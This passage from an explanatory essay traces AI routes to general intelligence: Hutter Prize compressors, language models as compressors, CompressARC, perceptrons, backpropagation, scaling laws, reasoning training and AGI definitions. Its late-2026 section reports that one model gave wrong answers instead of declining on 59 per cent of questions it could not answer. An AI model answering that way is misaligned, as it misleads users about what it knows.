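| enwik9 | July 2019 | phda9v1.8 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | 116,673,681 | starting point |
| enwik9 | May 2021 | starlit | Artemiy Margaritov | 115,352,938 | 1.1% |
| enwik9 | July 2023 | fast cmix | Saurabh Kumar | 114,156,155 | 1.0% |
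| enwik9 | February 2024 | fx-cmix | Kaido Orav | 112,578,322 | 1.4% |
| enwik9 | September 2024 | fx2-cmix | Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll | 110,793,128 | 1.6% |

Contestants cut the total for enwik8 by 17 per cent in eleven years and the total for enwik9 by 5 per cent in five. The enwik9 result roughly matched Hutter's forecast of at most about 1 per cent a year. In June 2026 the prize page still listed fx2-cmix as the latest winner. A newer entry, *cmix-obias*, makes that program faster and uses the time saved to run a larger neural network.

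### How the winning programs predict text

The winners use arithmetic coding, so almost all the work goes into predicting what comes next. fx2-cmix predicts one bit at a time and combines the predictions of 461 models. Each model looks at a different part of the context, such as the last few characters or the previous words. Suppose one model gives a probability of 0.9 that the next bit is 1, and another gives 0.6. The program combines them like this:

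1. It converts each probability p to ln(p/(1 − p)), which gives about 2.2 and 0.4.
2. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. With weights of 0.5, the sum s is 1.3.
3. It converts the sum back to a probability with 1/(1 + e<sup>−s</sup>), which gives 0.79.
4. When it sees the actual bit, it adjusts the weights. If the bit is 1, the more confident model gains more weight.

This is the arithmetic of a single artificial neuron. The program has many such mixers, and one of its models is a larger neural network that keeps a memory of earlier text.

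People wrote much of the rest by hand. In *fx2-cmix*, Orav and Knoll (2024) describe a dictionary of about 44,500 words, code that strips word endings, and special treatment for links, lists and templates. Some models skip articles and conjunctions, and adding code to recognise such words improved compression a lot.

Orav and Knoll also changed the order of the articles. They used a large commercial neural network to turn each article into a list of 1,024 numbers representing its content, and placed articles with similar numbers next to each other. An article about one river is easier to predict just after an article about another. The contest counts the bytes needed to store the new order, but not the network that produced it.

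### Hutter's reasons and Fraser's doubts

Hutter counts the size of the decompressor so that contestants cannot hide the text in it. Machine-learning researchers usually guard against this kind of cheating by testing a program on text that was not in its training data. But according to the Hutter Prize FAQ, nobody can be sure that the test text was absent from the training data of a network trained on much of the internet.

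The limits on computing are meant to reward ideas instead of expensive hardware. With unlimited computing, a contestant could search through all programs for the shortest one. Hutter also wanted people with ordinary computers to take part. The first winner had to cycle 8 km to a friend's house to test his code. Hutter excludes graphics processors because they favour methods that perform the same operation on many numbers at once, and he does not want to discourage others.

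Hutter hoped that a winning program might do well on some other AI task if given a thousand times the resources. There is little sign of this. cmix, the program that recent winners adapted, is still only a compressor. Without the contest's limits, it compresses enwik9 to 108.2 million bytes, only 2 per cent less than fx2-cmix's total.

In the lecture slides *The Hutter Prize*, Fraser (2026) doubts that a better score means more intelligence. A program that understands how an argument fits together has to be larger, and the understanding may not save enough bits to offset the added size. Wikipedia also has many regularities that a program can compress without understanding, such as formatting codes and standard phrases. It is unclear whether the winning programs learn meaning, grammar or just formatting. Fraser also suspects that recent entries fit enwik9 too closely to do as well on other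 text.

The rules allow this, since an entry only has to work on enwik9. Hutter argues that tuning a program to that file is harmless because it holds about as much non-visual knowledge as an average adult. He also expected major progress to come from programs that learn the rules of language from the data, rather than from people writing them in. On this point, fx2-cmix supports Fraser more than Hutter, because hand-written rules about words and formatting contributed to its record. A contest for general-purpose compressors, such as *The 2026 Algorithmic Information Theory Data Compression Challenge* (2026), avoids part of the problem.

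### Gwern's criticism

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who writes about AI, considers the contest sound in theory but irrelevant in practice. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* says it has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI in 20 years. Gwern compares the winners to hobbyists who squeeze impressive graphics into tiny programs, and suggests that the contest's most lasting contribution may be the two files, which other researchers use for comparison.

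The main problem, according to Gwern, is that AI has improved through scale, while the contest penalises it. Suppose a model is one terabyte larger than its rival and saves 0.01 bits on every byte of text:

- The extra terabyte costs 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits.
- At 0.01 bits per byte, the model has to compress 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> / 0.01 = 8 × 10<sup>14</sup> bytes to save that much.
- This is 800 terabytes, or 800,000 times the size of enwik9.

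On enwik9, the larger model would shorten the compressed text by 1.25 megabytes but add a million megabytes to the submission. A model larger than about 110 megabytes cannot win, even if it predicts every character perfectly. GPT-3, released in 2020, takes up about 350 gigabytes.

The record supports Gwern on the prize's influence. Between 2019 and 2024, contestants reduced the smallest compressed size of enwik9 by 5 per cent, while language models advanced from GPT-2 to systems that could solve competition mathematics. The winning compressors played no visible part in that advance.

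Gwern proposes a contest to predict future edits to Wikipedia. Since nobody could store those edits in a model in advance, contestants could use models of any size, within a fixed budget for running them. They would also receive the current champion's predictions and score only for improving on them. This would be closer to how researchers now develop AI, but it would give up the exact link with Kolmogorov complexity because the scoring would no longer penalize larger models.

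### Networks that learn as they compress

Gwern's calculation assumes that the compressed file includes the trained weights. Hutter points out that the network can instead be trained during compression. The network predicts the next piece of text, the program encodes that piece, and the network learns from it only afterward. The decompressor starts with the same untrained network and repeats the same steps, so it ends up with the same weights and the file doesn't need to include them.

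Mahoney's Large Text Compression Benchmark, which uses enwik9 but has no limits on hardware, shows how well this works. *tufazip* (Tommy He, 2026) describes a neural network with 163 million parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights) that compresses enwik9 to 105.4 million bytes. At two bytes per parameter, the trained network would be about three times that size, but the total doesn't include it. It includes the decompressor and a pre-trained starting network of 4.3 million bytes instead. The result is 5 per cent smaller than fx2-cmix's, but takes about a week on two of Nvidia's B200 graphics processors, according to *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* (Downing, 2026). By November 2026 about a dozen programs that combined neural networks with other methods had compressed the file further.

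The same method of counting makes large language models look much better. Suppose a developer trains a network once through 10 terabytes of text, and encoding the text with its predictions takes an average of 1 bit per byte, including the poor predictions at the start. The text then compresses to 1.25 terabytes plus a short training program, however large the network is. Training a huge network can therefore be good compression even by Hutter's strict standard, though it is useless for storing text because reading the text back would require repeating the whole training run. The contest's small file and limit on computing keep such networks out more than the rule that counts their size.

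### Language models as compressors

Delétang and colleagues tested how general this ability is in *Language Modeling Is Compression*. They used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model trained mainly on text. They cut photographs and speech recordings into small pieces, converted the bytes to text characters, and used the model's predictions for arithmetic coding.

| Data | Standard format | Chinchilla, not counting its size | Chinchilla, counting its size |
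|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | PNG: 58.5% of original size | 43.4% | about 14,000% |
| Speech | FLAC: 30.3% | 16.4% | about 14,000% |

The figures in the last column are so high because the model takes up about 140 gigabytes, while each dataset was only one gigabyte. This would be absurd for a purpose-built compressor. The other figures matter more as evidence about learning, because Chinchilla had to find the regularities in each image or recording as it went along. PNG and FLAC are common formats but not the best available, so the result doesn't show that a text model beats every specialised compressor.

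Delétang and colleagues also trained much smaller networks on Wikipedia alone, and compressing the photographs and speech with these networks made the files larger. Chinchilla was both bigger and trained on more varied text, so this comparison doesn't show which difference made it more general.

How well a language model compresses text depends heavily on whether the model's own size counts towards the total. Tacconelli (2026) used a small language model to compress enwik8 to 11.7 million bytes, far below the contest record of 15.3 million. But the model's weights take up about 500 million bytes, five times the size of the original file. The system also did well on a document published after the model was trained, so memorised text doesn't explain the whole result.

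Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, asked whether language models that compress text better are also more capable. They measured how many bits per character about 30 public models needed to encode recent text in three areas (general knowledge, programming and mathematics), and compared these figures with the models' average scores on 12 benchmarks. In each area, the correlation was about −0.95, so compression accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in scores.

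This is strong evidence that compression is a useful measure of such models. It is weaker evidence that compression produces the abilities, because more data and computing could improve both. Most of the models were also built and trained in similar ways. cmix compresses text well but could not attempt most of the benchmarks, so the relationship doesn't hold for every kind of compressor.

Huang and colleagues also tested only base models, which have learned from text but have had no further training. In its work on R1, DeepSeek trained a base model further by rewarding it for correct answers instead of likely text, and the model's score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 16 to 71 per cent. Measuring how well the base model compressed text would not have revealed most of this ability.

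### Solving a puzzle by compressing it

In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) tested compression on ARC-AGI-1 without using a large dataset. Chollet designed this set of puzzles to measure how well a system learns from a few examples. Each puzzle shows several pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns the input into the output. The solver has to apply the rule to a new input.

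Ideally, a program would search for the shortest program that prints the whole puzzle, with anything at all in the missing grid. A short program has to use the hidden rule to print the known outputs, so it will probably use the rule for the missing one too. But this search would take far too long. Liao and Gu's system, CompressARC, trains a small neural network on the puzzle instead:

1. The network starts with random weights and receives random numbers as input. It outputs a probability for each colour in each cell of every grid.
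2. The system estimates how many bits it would take to specify the input and to correct the network's errors in the known grids.
3. It adjusts the weights and the input to reduce this total. The missing grid doesn't count, so the network can fill it with anything.
4. After 2,000 rounds, which take about 20 minutes, the system reads its answer from the missing grid.

In one puzzle, light blue lines divide each grid into boxes, and the solver has to colour each box according to its position. After 50 rounds, CompressARC had copied the lines into the missing grid. By round 350 it was colouring most of the boxes correctly, and it eventually solved the puzzle. Liao and Gu then examined the input it had learned. Almost all the remaining information described where the lines were and which colour went with which direction, which is more or less what a person would need to write down.

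CompressARC solved 20 per cent of the evaluation puzzles. The scores below come from different sets of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, so small differences mean little:

| System | What it learned from | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard image network | The puzzle itself | 0.75% |
| CompressARC | The puzzle itself | 20% |
| Search through hand-written rules | Nothing | 40% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | ARC-AGI puzzles | 40.3% |
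| OpenAI's o3, December 2024 | Internet-scale data | 87.5% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | Internet-scale data | just over 90% |

A score of 20 per cent is surprising for a network with 76,000 parameters and no earlier training. Compression clearly helped it find rules, but so did the network's design, which Liao and Gu developed using the training puzzles. The network treats rotated or recoloured puzzles alike and has built-in operations for shifting and extending shapes. The standard image network had neither this design nor the same training objective, so the gap between 0.75 and 20 per cent doesn't show how much compression contributed. The system's measure of compressed size also ignores differences in the values of the weights, which makes it less strict than Hutter's.

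Liao and Gu call their method, CompressARC, a possible alternative or complementary route to AGI. "Complementary" seems more realistic, because CompressARC starts from scratch on every puzzle and, unlike a person or a language model, cannot use what it learned from earlier ones.

### Whether compression failed

Hutter's claim that a program should be smarter than people if it out-compresses them now looks wrong. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction*, Shlegeris and colleagues (2022) had people and models guess the next word or part of a word in ordinary web text. The people did worse than even a small version of GPT-3, which was much less capable at almost everything else. People don't practise this task, and their brains may predict more than they can report, but a program can evidently beat them at it without being generally intelligent.

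A small version of GPT-3 is far from an ideal compressor, so it does not refute Mahoney's argument about one. But his argument implies only that such a machine would answer as people do. Developers wanted models that reason and act more reliably than the people whose text they learn from, so they added reward-based training, tools and other methods. Compression provided much of the knowledge and ability in current models, but it was not enough on its own.

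Compression succeeded as a training objective. The theory deserves only limited credit, because speech-recognition researchers were already training models to predict words in the 1970s for practical reasons. But it did influence some important people. Shane Legg, who wrote the definition of intelligence with Hutter, co-founded DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, used compression in a 2023 talk to explain why learning from unlabelled data works.

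Compression mostly failed as a research programme. The people who worked on it directly produced a theory that nobody can run and a series of small improvements in file compression. They had chosen a good problem, but others made far more progress on it with large neural networks, using more data and computing than Hutter's contest allowed.

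## Neural networks and scale: the route that was abandoned and came back

The large neural networks that overtook the prize-winning compressors descend from the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in the 1950s. Supporters of this route thought the key problem was getting a machine to learn from examples. Most researchers gave up on the route in the 1960s and again in the 1990s.

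### The perceptron

Rosenblatt's machine had a grid of light sensors and a layer of association units, each wired to a few randomly chosen sensors. Active association units sent signals to an output unit, which added them up and responded if the total passed a threshold. Learning changed only the weights of these signals. The standard rule raises the active units' weights if the output unit should have responded but didn't, and lowers them if it responded by mistake. A theorem guarantees that this rule eventually finds weights that classify every example correctly, provided such weights exist.

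Rosenblatt (1958) calculated that a perceptron with 100 association units for each answer, after training on 100 squares and 100 circles, would recognise a shape it had seen 92 per cent of the time and a new one 85 per cent. Simulations on an IBM computer supported the main predictions. Rosenblatt also announced a machine that could identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". His evidence was a theorem about a modified perceptron that nobody had yet built. Without a teacher, the earlier version ended up giving the same response to everything.

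Rosenblatt thought perceptrons might one day help translate speech or explore space, but he expected no practical applications soon. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* quotes the *New York Times* headline from July 1958, "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself".

### Why one unit cannot compute exclusive-or

Exclusive-or is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a single unit multiplies the inputs by weights w<sub>1</sub> and w<sub>2</sub> and responds if the total exceeds a threshold t:

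1. When both inputs are 0, the total is 0 and the unit must not respond, so t is at least 0.
2. When only the first input is 1, the unit must respond, so w<sub>1</sub> is greater than t.
3. When only the second input is 1, it must also respond, so w<sub>2</sub> is greater than t.
4. Therefore w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> is greater than 2t, which is at least t.
5. When both inputs are 1, the total is w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>, so the unit responds when it shouldn't.

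No choice of weights avoids this, but one extra unit does. Let a hidden unit, placed between the inputs and the output, respond only when both inputs are 1, and then take 2 away from the output unit's total. With input weights of 1 and an output threshold of 0.5, the network gives the right answer every time:

| Inputs | Hidden unit | Output unit's total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
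| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

Researchers knew the problem and this solution by 1961, but they lacked a reliable rule for training hidden units, so a person had to work out the weights.

Minsky and Papert (1969) proved much more general results in *Perceptrons*. One is that a perceptron can compute parity, or whether an odd number of sensors are on, only if at least one association unit is connected to every sensor. This requirement defeats the purpose of combining many small observations. Liu (2023) explains the proof in *Reading Perceptrons*.

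Minsky and Papert also proved that a perceptron cannot tell whether a figure is all in one piece if each association unit sees only a small area. They used a long figure in two pieces. As with exclusive-or, a change at either end joined the pieces, but changes at both ends left two pieces again. For the perceptron to recognize the joined figures, each change alone has to push its total over the threshold. Because no unit sees both ends, making both changes adds both increases, and the perceptron wrongly accepts the figure as one piece.

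These theorems are correct, but they cover only networks with one trainable layer and restricted association units. Minsky and Papert had only an "intuitive judgement" that extending the work to more trainable layers would be sterile, and they called for research to confirm or reject it. *Minsky and Papert's Analysis* contrasts the theorems with the conclusions many people drew from them, such as the belief that neural networks in general cannot compute exclusive-or. Minsky and Papert also observed that making the machines larger or running them longer usually didn't help much, which was a fair description of the experiments of the time but a poor predictor of later results.

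Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied that people also can't see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots. This was a reasonable answer for anyone trying to model human vision, but it didn't show how to train more layers.

The book was only one cause of the decline. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had repeatedly failed to train networks with several layers, and by the mid-1960s it was moving to other work. Engineers later used its learning rule for a single layer to cancel echoes on telephone lines.

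### Backpropagation

*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) showed how to train hidden units. Several groups had found the method independently during the 1970s and 1980s, according to LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015).

A perceptron's output unit is either on or off, so a tiny change to a weight usually has no effect and gives no clue about which direction would help. Rumelhart and colleagues used units whose output varies smoothly between 0 and 1. Backpropagation then calculates how much each weight affects the error, working backwards from the output. Suppose a hidden unit with an output of 0.5 feeds an output unit through a weight of 2, and the final output y is 0.8 when it should be 1:

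1. The error is ½(y − 1)<sup>2</sup>, which changes with y at a rate of y − 1 = −0.2.
2. The output changes with the unit's total at a rate of y(1 − y) = 0.16, so the error changes with the total at a rate of −0.2 × 0.16 = −0.032.
3. The total changes with the weight at a rate of 0.5, the hidden unit's output. The error therefore changes with the weight at a rate of −0.016, and raising the weight slightly reduces the error.
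4. The total changes with the hidden unit's output at a rate of 2, the weight. The error therefore changes with that output at a rate of −0.064, and the same steps can now be repeated for the weights that feed the hidden unit.

The program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, then repeats the process. In one experiment, Rumelhart and colleagues used 104 facts, such as who Colin's aunts are, from two family trees, one English and one Italian. They trained a network on 100 of these facts, and it got the other four right. Its hidden units had come to represent nationality, generation and branch of the family, although the input included none of these.

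This was good evidence against the judgement that more layers would be sterile, but it did not prove that the method always works. Training can stop at a local minimum, where every small change increases the error even though a much better setting exists. Rumelhart and colleagues reported that poor local minima were very rare in practice.

### The second retreat and the return

LeCun and colleagues recall that by the late 1990s, many researchers had come to believe that training a neural network would get stuck in poor local minima. Nobody had proved this for large networks, and it turned out to be wrong. Large networks nearly always reach solutions of similar quality, whatever weights they start with.

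Researchers had good reasons to leave neural networks in the 1990s. Other methods were easier to apply and did as well or better on many problems, according to KDnuggets' *Talking Machine* (2015). Bengio had to pressure students to work on neural networks because they feared that journals and conferences would reject their papers, and some did. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes a 2008 lecture at Princeton that made neural networks seem like a backwater. The comparison with other methods was fair for the datasets and computers of the time. LeCun, quoted by Deep Dojo, says such objections become "moot" with lots of data, very large networks and very fast computers.

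In 2006 researchers found that they could train deep networks, which have many layers, by first teaching each layer to reconstruct its own input. Graphics processors then made training 10 or 20 times faster, and by 2012 deep networks were recognising speech on Android phones. The same year, a deep network almost halved the error rate in ImageNet, a contest to recognise a thousand kinds of object in photographs. *Deep Learning for AI* (Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, 2021) describes this network as basically a type that LeCun had been developing for many years. The main differences were that it learned from more than a million labelled images and used several graphics processors efficiently. The turning point was less sudden than the ImageNet result suggests, since *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* points out that a similar system had already beaten people at recognising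 traffic signs in a 2011 contest.

ImageNet showed that scale worked for perception. But in 2021 Bengio and colleagues wrote that networks still had serious weaknesses: they needed too many labelled examples, performed poorly in unfamiliar conditions, and had barely begun to handle tasks that take a deliberate series of steps.

### Predicting the next token

Language models need no labels for most of their training, because the text contains the answers. Developers split it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. From the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that actually follows. Converted to bits, the loss is the space that token would take up in a file compressed using these probabilities, so when backpropagation reduces the average loss, the network compresses the text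 better.

Most of these models are transformers, a design from 2017. For each token, a transformer scores how relevant the earlier tokens are, converts the scores to weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to combine information from those tokens. The model can therefore link a pronoun to a name many sentences back. OpenAI trained GPT-3, a transformer from 2020, only to predict text, but it could also translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples in its input.

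### Scaling laws

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss falls smoothly and predictably as developers increase parameters, data and computation. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), who trained Chinchilla at DeepMind, fitted this formula:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N<sup>0.34</sup> + 410.7 / D<sup>0.28</sup>

L is the average loss per token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The first term is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The other two terms are the added loss from having limited parameters and limited data. The table gives the values for Chinchilla, for Gopher (an earlier DeepMind model) and for a hypothetical model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and data.

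| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Cost of limited size | Cost of limited data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Ten times Chinchilla | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |

Gopher and Chinchilla were trained with roughly the same amount of computation, but Chinchilla was the better model, scoring 67.6 per cent on a broad test of knowledge against Gopher's 60 per cent. According to the formula, the imaginary model needs 100 times as much computation as Chinchilla, and this only halves the part of the loss above 1.69. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found errors in the fit and proposed different constants, but the formula's general shape is the same.

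The scaling law describes average loss, but not which abilities a model will have at a given loss or whether a low enough loss would amount to general intelligence. People who expected larger models to lead to AGI had to extrapolate from the abilities that had already appeared.

### Human feedback, reasoning and tools

Developers then added other kinds of training. A model that has only learned to predict text may follow a question with more questions. To correct this, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI had people rank several answers to the same request. They trained a second network to predict the rankings, then trained the language model to produce answers that this network scored highly. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

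Developers next added the reward-based training on reasoning that DeepSeek later used for R1. OpenAI's o1, an early example from 2024, solved 74 per cent of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition, compared with 12 per cent for the company's earlier GPT-4o. Its results improved with more of this training and with more computing time for each problem.

Tools let a model act by writing commands, such as a web search or a short program. Other software runs each command and adds the result to the model's input. *SWE-agent* (Yang et al., 2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo tools for reading, editing and testing code. The model fixed 12.5 per cent of a set of real software problems, up from 1.3 per cent when it only received relevant files and wrote an answer.

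### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), argues from the history of AI that general methods that use more computation win in the end, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers still build in their own knowledge, he argues, which is satisfying and helps at first but later limits progress. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where large-scale search or learning beat methods based on human understanding. He concludes that researchers should build in only methods for discovering things, because the contents of minds are too complex to write down.

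On this reading, Simon, Feigenbaum and Lenat erred by supplying the missing ingredient by hand rather than by choosing the wrong one. This explanation fits expert systems and Cyc very well, and Gwern's criticism of the Hutter Prize is a version of the same argument.

Other cases fit less well. Resolution is a fully general method, and the Fifth Generation project gave it much faster hardware, but this did not produce intelligent machines. AIXItl is even more general and can use any amount of computation, but it would need far more than anyone will ever have. Sutton advises choosing methods that keep improving with more computation, but researchers often can't tell in advance which ones will. Minsky and Papert found that the perceptrons of the 1960s did not keep improving in this way.

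DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that scaling has kept outperforming other approaches but asks where Sutton's lesson stops applying, since some problems may not be similar enough to search or learning. Brooks replied to Sutton in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. For example, people designed image networks to recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture, so the networks didn't have to learn this. Sutton mentions such built-in features but treats them as minor.

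Better methods have mattered too. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. But it also found that increases in computation had contributed even more, which supports Sutton's argument.

Language models may also not be an example of the lesson, because they learn from text that people wrote. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton acknowledged that they use enormous amounts of computation, but he also called them a way of putting in human knowledge and expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Training on reasoning is a step toward such systems.

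### Where things stand in December 2026

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* (Epoch AI, November 2026) reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best. The record had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gain equalled about four months of progress at that rate.

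Mathematics has changed most visibly. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as solved in six months, more than in all of 1992 to 2025.

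AI also does a growing share of AI research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

Neural networks still have some old faults. Artificial Analysis (November 2026), in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer on 59 per cent of the questions it could not answer correctly. The rate for Google's Gemini 4 Argon was 4 per cent in the same firm's October tests, so the method doesn't inevitably produce this behaviour. In programming, the highest score in Anthropic's November comparison on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a project's maintainer would accept a change, was Claude Fable 5.2's 49.1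 per cent.

### Whether this is already AGI

People who agree about what these systems can do still disagree about whether to call them AGI, mostly because they define it differently. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the models of 2023 already had the most important features of AGI, since they could attempt an enormous variety of tasks, including ones their developers had not planned for. Chen and colleagues (2026) argued similarly in *Nature* that general intelligence doesn't require perfection or every human ability, since no person is good at everything.

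*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) sets a stricter standard by requiring AI to match the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. It divides these abilities into ten areas and gives GPT-5 57 per cent overall, with zero for storing new long-term memories. Under this definition, a brilliant mathematician who could not remember yesterday's work would fall well short. OpenAI's 2018 charter instead defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Claude's share of Anthropic's research suggests that AI has not yet met this definition, even in a field that suits it unusually well.

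If AGI means a machine that can do the range of intellectual tasks that people can do, whether the best models qualify depends on how complete that range has to be. They cover more subjects than any individual and outperform nearly everyone in several of them, but they are unreliable at some ordinary tasks, such as identifying questions they can't answer. The case for calling them AGI is strong if the definition averages over tasks, but much weaker if it requires competence at every common task.

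### Is scale another single ingredient?

The narrowest claim for scale is that predicting text with ever larger networks is enough to reach general intelligence. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, is a useful test because it was a very large model without special training on reasoning. It solved about 37 per cent of the problems in the mathematics competition on which o1 had already reached 74 per cent. More text prediction might eventually have closed the gap, but training on reasoning closed it sooner and at lower cost. Scaling up text prediction therefore looks like another ingredient that was important but not enough.

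A broader claim, closer to Sutton's, is that general learning methods will be enough if they get more and more computation. Human feedback and training on reasoning both fit this claim, since they are also learning methods that improve with scale. The broader claim has a better record than any earlier claim, because the same basic method has kept improving over many orders of magnitude of computation and across subjects that once needed separate programs. But it is also harder to refute. Whenever a model lacks some ability, a supporter can say that it needs more computation or another general method, and the claim doesn't limit how many methods might be needed.

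## What the routes had in common and where they differed

The seven routes had very different outcomes. The table labels the four meanings of failure "insufficient" (solving the key problem did not bring generality), "unsolved", "overtaken" (by another route) and "absorbed" (into something else).

| Route | Key problem | Early success | Where it stopped | Meaning of failure | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
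| Formal logic | Common-sense reasoning | Some 350 theorems proved in 1959 | Choosing relevant facts; the frame problem | Unsolved, overtaken, absorbed | Proof checkers |
| Heuristic search | Choosing which steps to try | 38 theorems from *Principia Mathematica* | People had to formulate each problem | Insufficient (chess), absorbed | Search in AlphaZero |
| AM and EURISKO | Finding new heuristics | Prime numbers; two Traveller titles | Discoveries dried up | Unsolved | A similar search in AlphaEvolve |
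| Expert systems | Getting specialist knowledge into a machine | MYCIN matched specialists at choosing drugs | Brittleness and upkeep | Solved only in narrow fields, then overtaken | The principle that knowledge matters |
| Cyc | Common-sense knowledge | About a million assertions by 1995 | Never taught itself by reading | Unsolved, overtaken | A commercial knowledge base |
| Compression | Predicting data well | Proof that an ideal predictor makes few errors | The ideal is uncomputable | Overtaken, insufficient, absorbed | The training objective of language models |
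| Neural networks | Learning from examples | Telling squares from circles | Hidden layers, then too little data and computing | Abandoned twice; text prediction alone insufficient | The leading AI systems |

Chess is the clearest refutation of a sufficiency claim, followed by text prediction. Programs beat people at both without becoming generally intelligent.

It is harder to judge whether common sense would have been enough for general intelligence. Training on text largely produced it where hand-coding had failed, but the same training also supplied grammar, programming, history and much else. Nobody has built a machine that has common sense and little more.

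The compression researchers had a good objective but too little computing. Supporters of neural networks had a good method but, for decades, also had too little computing. Rosenblatt's 1958 calculation concerned 100 association units for each answer, while Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters. The comparisons that led researchers away from neural networks in the 1990s were therefore fair but misleading.

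In most of the early successes, people had also done part of the work, which was easy to overlook. McCarthy picked the premises for the trip to the airport, Newell's team ranked the differences for GPS, and a physician had already examined MYCIN's patients. People had to do this work again for each new subject. Neural networks need less of this work because the same training procedure works on many subjects, though people still supply the text and often the tests.

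### Connell and Livingston's four paths

Jonathan Connell of IBM and the psychologist Kenneth Livingston proposed a way to sort such routes before language models took over. Connell and Livingston (2007), in *Four Paths to AI*, grouped proposals by the kind of argument behind them:

| Path | Cases that fit | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Add a missing mechanism | Default reasoning in logic | The gap it fills may be the wrong one |
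| Find the right core principle | Compression | Everything else depends on a bad choice |
| Add more of something | Logical axioms, common-sense facts, deeper search, self-improvement | More may stop helping |
| Copy nature | Neural networks | The copied details may not matter, like feathers on an aeroplane |

Logic appears twice because some supporters thought ordinary first-order logic was adequate and machines just needed more axioms, while others wanted a new kind of logic. Cyc fits the third path almost exactly. Connell and Livingston describe a camp that wants to give a system "the million or so facts" behind everyday life, and Lenat's original plan for Cyc was to write a million axioms. EURISKO fits their category of self-improving systems, whose supporters expect small steps to add up as long as nothing limits them. EURISKO was limited by a shortage of rules for making rules.

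Expert systems fit the scheme less well, since most of their builders wanted useful products and did not expect that adding more rules would produce a mind. Compression has only a small place in the scheme, as a benefit of forming abstract categories, whereas Hutter made it the goal.

Connell and Livingston's four paths are better for classifying people's arguments than for classifying machines, and neural networks fit them worst. Connell and Livingston listed neural networks under copying nature, but by 2020 the main argument for them relied on adding more data and computing. The networks also copied the brain only loosely, and much of the biology they left out turned out to be unnecessary for language or mathematics. A current language model draws on all four paths: a design that began as an imitation of the brain, prediction as a core principle, far more data, and added mechanisms such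 as training on human feedback.

The third path raises the question of whether anyone can tell in advance how much of a resource is enough. The Cyc team could not, as its rising estimates showed. Scaling laws helped neural-network researchers estimate the resources needed to reach a given average loss, but not those needed for a given ability.

### Why early successes misled

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, the logician who had objected to the Advice Taker, called one common mistake the first-step fallacy. *A History of First Step Fallacies* (Dreyfus, 2012) describes it as treating limited early success as evidence that a project will eventually succeed. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress towards landing on the moon.

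In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) lists four mistakes that she thinks explain decades of overconfidence. One is the belief that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. Chess is a good example, because Deep Blue's chess knowledge was of no use for anything else. Mitchell also cites GPT-3, which someone had called a step towards general intelligence. That description has held up much better, since developers went on to build far more capable systems by extending the same method. It was already clear in 2021 that GPT-3 could do many things moderately well, whereas Deep Blue had played a single game extremely well.

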